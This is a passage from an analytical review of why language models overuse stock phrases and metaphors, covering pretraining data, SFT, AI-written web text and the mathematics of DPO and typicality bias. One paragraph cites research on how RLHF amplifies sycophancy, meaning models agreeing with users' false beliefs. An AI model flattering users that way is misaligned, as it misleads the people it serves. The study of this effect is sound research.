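Before these experiments, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case that post-training changes little. It reported that alignment changes only a small share of a model's token choices. Post-training could still have a large effect on stock phrases. In the earlier invented example, it changed one token choice in every 1,000 and made a phrase ten times as common.

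Fortier and colleagues go further and conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their repetition test limits this conclusion, since a few copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to introduce that metaphor. Real SFT data also contains repetition. Going by the shares that Hamilton and Mimno reported, about 2,000 stories in Olmo 3's SFT data contain at least one of the eleven core words they identified, and names such as "Elias" are rare in Olmo 3's pretraining fiction. But the SFT stories answer many different prompts, whereas the copies of the sandwich metaphor all answered the prompt used in the test.

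Other experiments have produced habits that a base model would be unlikely to show without fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about human characters can pass the characters' traits to the assistant, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. According to the paper, such quirks are unlikely to come from any coherent character the model learned in pretraining.

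Whether training introduced a habit or amplified an existing one is also hard to test. Suppose a base model uses an image in 1 percent of its metaphors. The chance that 100 sampled metaphors contain no example of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 90 percent. The base model may therefore occasionally use an image that never appears in the samples. If SFT then raised that image to half of all answers, it would look like SFT had introduced it.

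In explaining overuse, how much post-training increases a phrase's frequency matters more than whether the base model could already produce the phrase. Nearly every stock phrase appears in the pretraining text, so a base model will almost never give one a probability of zero. If the base model uses a phrase at the human rate and post-training makes it 30 times as common, post-training accounts for all the overuse.

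SFT can also change which favorite appears. Three of Llama's five favorites changed after the small round of SFT that taught only the format, although the prompts were also different. With the assistant-style prompt, the base model compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to light. After SFT, the model compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may have several sets of associations and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones.

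Something similar may have happened to Olmo 3. Its 7-billion-parameter base model called time a thief more often than a river, but the sample answers from its SFT, DPO and finished checkpoints all call time a river. With only one answer per checkpoint, this is weak evidence, but it fits the results in *Artificial Hivemind*, where 43 finished open-weight models used the river metaphor about 20 times as often as the thief. If the pattern holds, both metaphors came from the base models, and post-training made the model families more alike by favoring one of them.

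The same-data swap by Sun and colleagues also suggests that a large SFT set can override much of the difference between two base models. Fortier and colleagues changed only a few examples at a time in a set of about 1,000, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data has 2.15 million prompts. They acknowledge that broader changes could have different effects. Fortier and colleagues also trained only one base model and tested only a single choice of noun. Their results don't show that Llama's base model would readily write "a testament to" in an encyclopedia article or name a heroine Elara.

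Their preliminary check of pretraining data found that frequency alone doesn't predict which answers a model converges on. Izzo found a similar limit in Pythia for common contexts that can continue in many ways. The favored answers may depend on which texts the model associates with a request, so it especially matters where the assistant-style text in pretraining came from.

### Assistant text in pretraining

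A base model that has learned from chatbot conversations could treat "Sure! Happy to help." as the start of another one and continue with the kind of metaphor a chatbot would choose. It would then have learned its preference for river or thief metaphors in pretraining, but the preference would have originated in the post-training of some earlier model.

The helpful manner of an AI assistant may also come partly from human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of instruction-tuned models that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. Pushing the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B in that direction tended to make them describe themselves as helpful types of people. The association with being an AI mostly came later, in post-training. The experiment didn't test whether particular phrases come with the helpful manner.

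In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

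Those growth rates put the share at about 11 percent at the start of 2025, just after Olmo 3's web text ends. The average share in Olmo 3's pretraining data could be much lower, because that data includes crawls from years before chatbots were widely used. Mistral 7B was released in 2023, so chatbot text had even less time to accumulate in its training data. The figures also count pages rather than words, and they include pages that AI only edited.

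Filtering could reduce or increase the effect of AI text. On the websites that other sites link to most, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites. A developer who favored well-connected sites would therefore collect less of it, while one who filtered for fluent explanations might collect more.

Olmo 3's quality filter may favor chatbot-like writing. The filter is a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples include human explanations from Reddit and three collections made up largely of language models' answers to users (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat). The bad examples are a sample of ordinary web pages. The Olmo 3 team repeated the highest-ranked pages in pretraining, so a page that a person wrote in 2015 could appear more often because it resembles ChatGPT's prose.

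The ChatGPT conversations in UltraChat, which Zephyr was trained on directly, thus also helped determine which web pages Olmo 3 was trained on. This influence is much weaker, since the classifier only selects pages and may respond more to their subject than to their phrasing. One could measure it by comparing how often "a testament to" appears in each of the 20 quality levels into which the team sorted the web text on each topic.

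Developers deliberately add instruction data during midtraining. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's midtraining collection included 17 billion tokens from Flan, so the practice predates Olmo 3. Flan consists mainly of older test questions rewritten as instructions, so it is more likely to teach a question-and-answer format than the adjectives that chatbots overuse. The Tülu 3 conversations in Olmo 3's midtraining are a more plausible source of stock phrases because they include many answers by recent models.

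The Olmo 3 team found that a base model easily copies patterns from such data. In small trial runs, they left in the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The base model then wrote those markers in its own output, and its score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 49 percent to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find its answers, so the team removed the markers from the final data.

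The team had good reason to keep the conversations themselves. In a separate trial, a base model trained on a mixture with instruction and reasoning data scored higher on every group of tests than one trained on a mixture of the same size without it. Counting stock phrases in the two models' output would show how many the assistant-style data adds before post-training, though the reasoning examples would account for part of any difference.

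This overlap complicates the experiments on metaphors. The Olmo 3 base model that called time a thief had already been trained on assistant conversations. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other two base models. Milička and colleagues have the same concern about Llama and Mistral. Their cleaner example, davinci-002, did especially well on a measure of how explicitly a text identifies the things it refers to, on which most other models failed. But the model also had no instruction tuning, so its success can't be credited to cleaner pretraining text alone.

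Pythia would allow a better test because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Researchers could give it the same assistant-style prompts and compare its metaphors with those of newer base models and of people. If Pythia also chose rivers and thieves far more often than people do, the habit could not have come from ChatGPT's prose. If only the newer base models did so, chatbot text in pretraining would be a likely cause, although those models are also larger and have learned from far more text. Comparing Olmo 3's published checkpoints from before and after midtraining would avoid that problem, since they have the same design and size and share all earlier training.

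## The theory of how preference training amplifies a phrase

Preference training can make a phrase much more common even if wording barely affects how people or models judge the answers. The mathematics behind the method explains how this happens and why the effects of the base model and the recipe are hard to separate.

### The objective and its solution

Preference training balances two aims. The model should give answers that earn a high reward, a score that reflects the judges' preferences, but it should also stay close to a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an objective that older methods also use:

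maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The KL divergence term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Developers choose the penalty's weight, β.

If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution for a given prompt would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β)

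- π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y.
- π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving the same answer.
- r(y) is the reward for that answer.
- β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the reward change the probabilities more.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula multiplies the two parts, so an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

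### How a small preference can grow

Preference data records choices rather than rewards. To convert one into the other, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that judges prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In Juzek and Ward's experiment, raters chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4 percent of the time. If that difference is real, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096.

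Suppose a phrase appears in 1 percent of the reference model's answers, and answers with it earn 0.096 more than answers without it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give a form of the solution that makes the result easy to calculate. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6 and the phrase appears in about 2.6 percent of answers. With β = 0.02, they rise by a factor of 122 and it appears in about 55 percent. Without any penalty, even a tiny preference would determine the model's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that 51 percent of people prefer, which a model that maximizes reward alone would give every time.

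These figures describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. The raters also compared whole abstracts, not single phrases. If ten words had contributed equally to their preference, each would have a reward gap of only 0.0096, and training with β = 0.02 would raise a word from 1 percent to 1.6 percent instead of 55 percent.

Judges don't have to like a phrase for it to spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why models agree with users' false beliefs, but their result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For a phrase, it amounts to

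new odds = old odds × (average of exp(r ÷ β) with the phrase ÷ average of exp(r ÷ β) without it)

If "a testament to" mostly appears in long, polished answers and judges reward those, the phrase will become more common along with them.

Preference training can amplify a phrase even when answers with it are slightly worse on average, if a few of them are excellent. Suppose every answer without the phrase gets a reward of 0, while 99 percent of the answers with it get −0.1 and the other 1 percent get 1. With β = 1, the odds of the phrase fall by about 8 percent, but with β = 0.1 they rise about 220-fold, because the exponential gives the few best answers much more weight. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, differences in reward predicted whether agreement with users would rise or fall, which supports the general mechanism but doesn't test it on wording.

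### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that judges have a more general bias toward typical text. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have seen before and tend to find easily processed statements more truthful. As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that the reference model gives an answer:

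r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is how good the answer actually is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y) ÷ β)

When several answers are equally good, only the first part matters. Suppose the reference model assigns three phrases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common phrase has become dominant even though the judges have no preference among the three.

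To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5's. In the fitted model, an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its advantage in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

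This is good evidence that raters favor text that is probable under a base model, but the estimated α of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula. The estimate uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.57 ÷ 200, or about 0.003. With β = 0.1, the power is then 1.03, which raises the most common of the three phrases only from 50 to 50.5 percent. Using 0.57 directly would incorrectly give a power of 6.7 and a rise to 97 percent.

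Matching answers on correctness also doesn't remove other differences in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

The pattern also appears with AI judges. In UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-graded dataset used to train Zephyr, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 57.5 to 60.2 percent of pairs. The answers in each pair were not matched on correctness, so some of the agreement may reflect the models' ability to recognize better answers.

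In the method that gives the paper its name, the user asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities. On a story-writing task, this raised average diversity from 22.2 to 34.7 percent, which suggests that post-training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it. But asking for several stories without probabilities raised it to 29.6 percent, so more than half of the gain came from requesting a list. The result doesn't show that typicality bias caused the original lack of variety.

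### Why the shares need not add up

The solution depends on both the reference model and the reward, so the same reward can have very different effects in two model families. This table shows the effect of the earlier reward gap of 0.096 on two starting rates.

| Rate in the reference model | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 55% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 93% |

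With the first reference model as the starting point and β = 0.02, switching to the second model adds 9 percentage points, and training the first model adds 54. Doing both adds 92 points, which is 29 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Those 29 points come from the combination, so assigning them to either the base model or the recipe requires an arbitrary rule.

The choice of scale also affects a crossed experiment. Training makes the phrase 55 times as common in the first model but only 9.3 times as common in the second, because a rate can't exceed 100 percent. Measured by rates, the interaction would be about 6, even though both models are trained with the same reward. The odds rise 122-fold in both models, so odds are the better scale for phrases that become very common.

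Typicality bias makes the effect of preference training depend on the reference model, even on the odds scale. Suppose two phrases compete, and one family's reference model prefers the first by 60 to 40 while another's prefers the second by the same margin. Raising the odds to the power of 3 widens both margins to about 77 to 23, so identical preference data would make the families differ more. Two families that start with the same favorite would both use it more, but their rates could still move apart, as when 60 and 70 percent become about 77 and 93 percent.

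A strong habit in the reference model can also outweigh the judges' preferences. If the model gives one answer 99 percent of the time and judges prefer the alternative by 70 to 30, training with β = 1 raises the alternative to only 2.3 percent. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and found that its preference between the two was often close to 0 or 100 percent, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since longer answers usually have much lower probabilities, so such lopsided figures don't necessarily reflect habits of wording.

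The reward itself may depend on the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma using the same preference data and settings. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama reward model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma one did, and words about relationships lower. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In a separate set of runs, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to remove most of the gap.

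Both reward models started from instruction-tuned versions, but the pretrained models showed the same difference in their word probabilities. Christian and colleagues tested words about values rather than style, but their results mean that a developer who builds a reward model from the base model may bring some of the base model's preferences into the training recipe.

### What each account predicts

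Typicality bias and a reward for one particular phrase leave different traces.

| | Typicality bias | Reward for a particular phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | The phrase is already a favorite | The phrase may be rare |
| Equally good alternatives | Less common ones lose ground | A rare one can overtake a common one |
| Preference data | Chosen answers contain more probable wording in general | Chosen answers contain the phrase more often, even compared with equally probable wording |
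| Same preference data, different reference models | Each model's own favorites grow | The same phrase grows in both |

The river metaphor for time fits the first pattern in Llama, whose base model already favored it. "Elias" in Olmo 3 looks more like the second, because the name is rare in pretraining fiction. But the SFT checkpoint may already favor the name when given a plain request for a story. Deciding between the two accounts would require measuring how often the name appears just before DPO, with the same prompts.

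The formula also gives the reward needed to explain such a rise. Suppose a name appears in 0.1 percent of an SFT checkpoint's stories and in half of them after preference training. With β = 0.1, judges comparing otherwise similar stories would have to prefer the one with the name 67 percent of the time. With β = 0.02, 53 percent would be enough. A 67 percent preference should be easy to detect in a few hundred such pairs, but detecting a 53 percent preference would take thousands.

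The two effects can also oppose each other. If a phrase has a probability of 1 percent, its only alternative has 99 percent and α is 0.2, typicality bias lowers the phrase's reward relative to the alternative by 0.2 × ln 99, or about 0.92. To keep the phrase from becoming rarer, judges who found the two equally familiar would have to prefer it 71 percent of the time.

### Where training departs from the formula

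DPO is meant to reach the same solution but trains on a fixed set of pairs. If each pair was judged only once, the data don't show whether raters would prefer the chosen answer 52 percent of the time or 100 percent. DPO can then keep widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this overfitting left even the chosen answers with almost no probability. The probability of a phrase that happens to appear in the chosen answers could therefore change much more than the formula predicts.

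Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and the older method pursue different objectives whenever the reference model is too strongly biased against the preferred answer. The first worked example is such a case, since judges favor the phrase but the ideal model still uses it in only 2.6 percent of answers. Their conclusion seems too strong when the data contains the exact preference rates and the model can represent any set of probabilities, because DPO's loss is then lowest at the same odds that the formula gives.

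Real models can't adjust every answer separately, because all answers depend on the same weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can therefore make the best answer less likely, even with unlimited, accurate data. In its example, three answers start out equally likely, and the model has a single adjustable number that raises the first answer's probability as it lowers the second's. The second answer is the best and the third is the worst. If most pairs compare the first with the third, DPO raises the first because it usually wins, which lowers the second. The effect on a stock phrase may therefore depend on how often it appears in the pairs, as well as on how much judges like it.

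*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a bias among raters can pass through a reward model into a finished assistant, but notes that the size of this effect in actual systems has not yet been measured.

The formula also has little bearing on phrases copied from a teacher, because SFT involves no reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its diversity at SFT. Its final reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues, so the formula doesn't cover that stage either.

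SFT enters the formula only through π_ref. If a model learned "a testament to" from GPT-4o's answers during SFT, the reference model would already use the phrase when DPO began. Typicality bias could then amplify it just as it would a phrase from pretraining, so comparing only the SFT and DPO checkpoints can't show whether the phrase came from SFT or pretraining.
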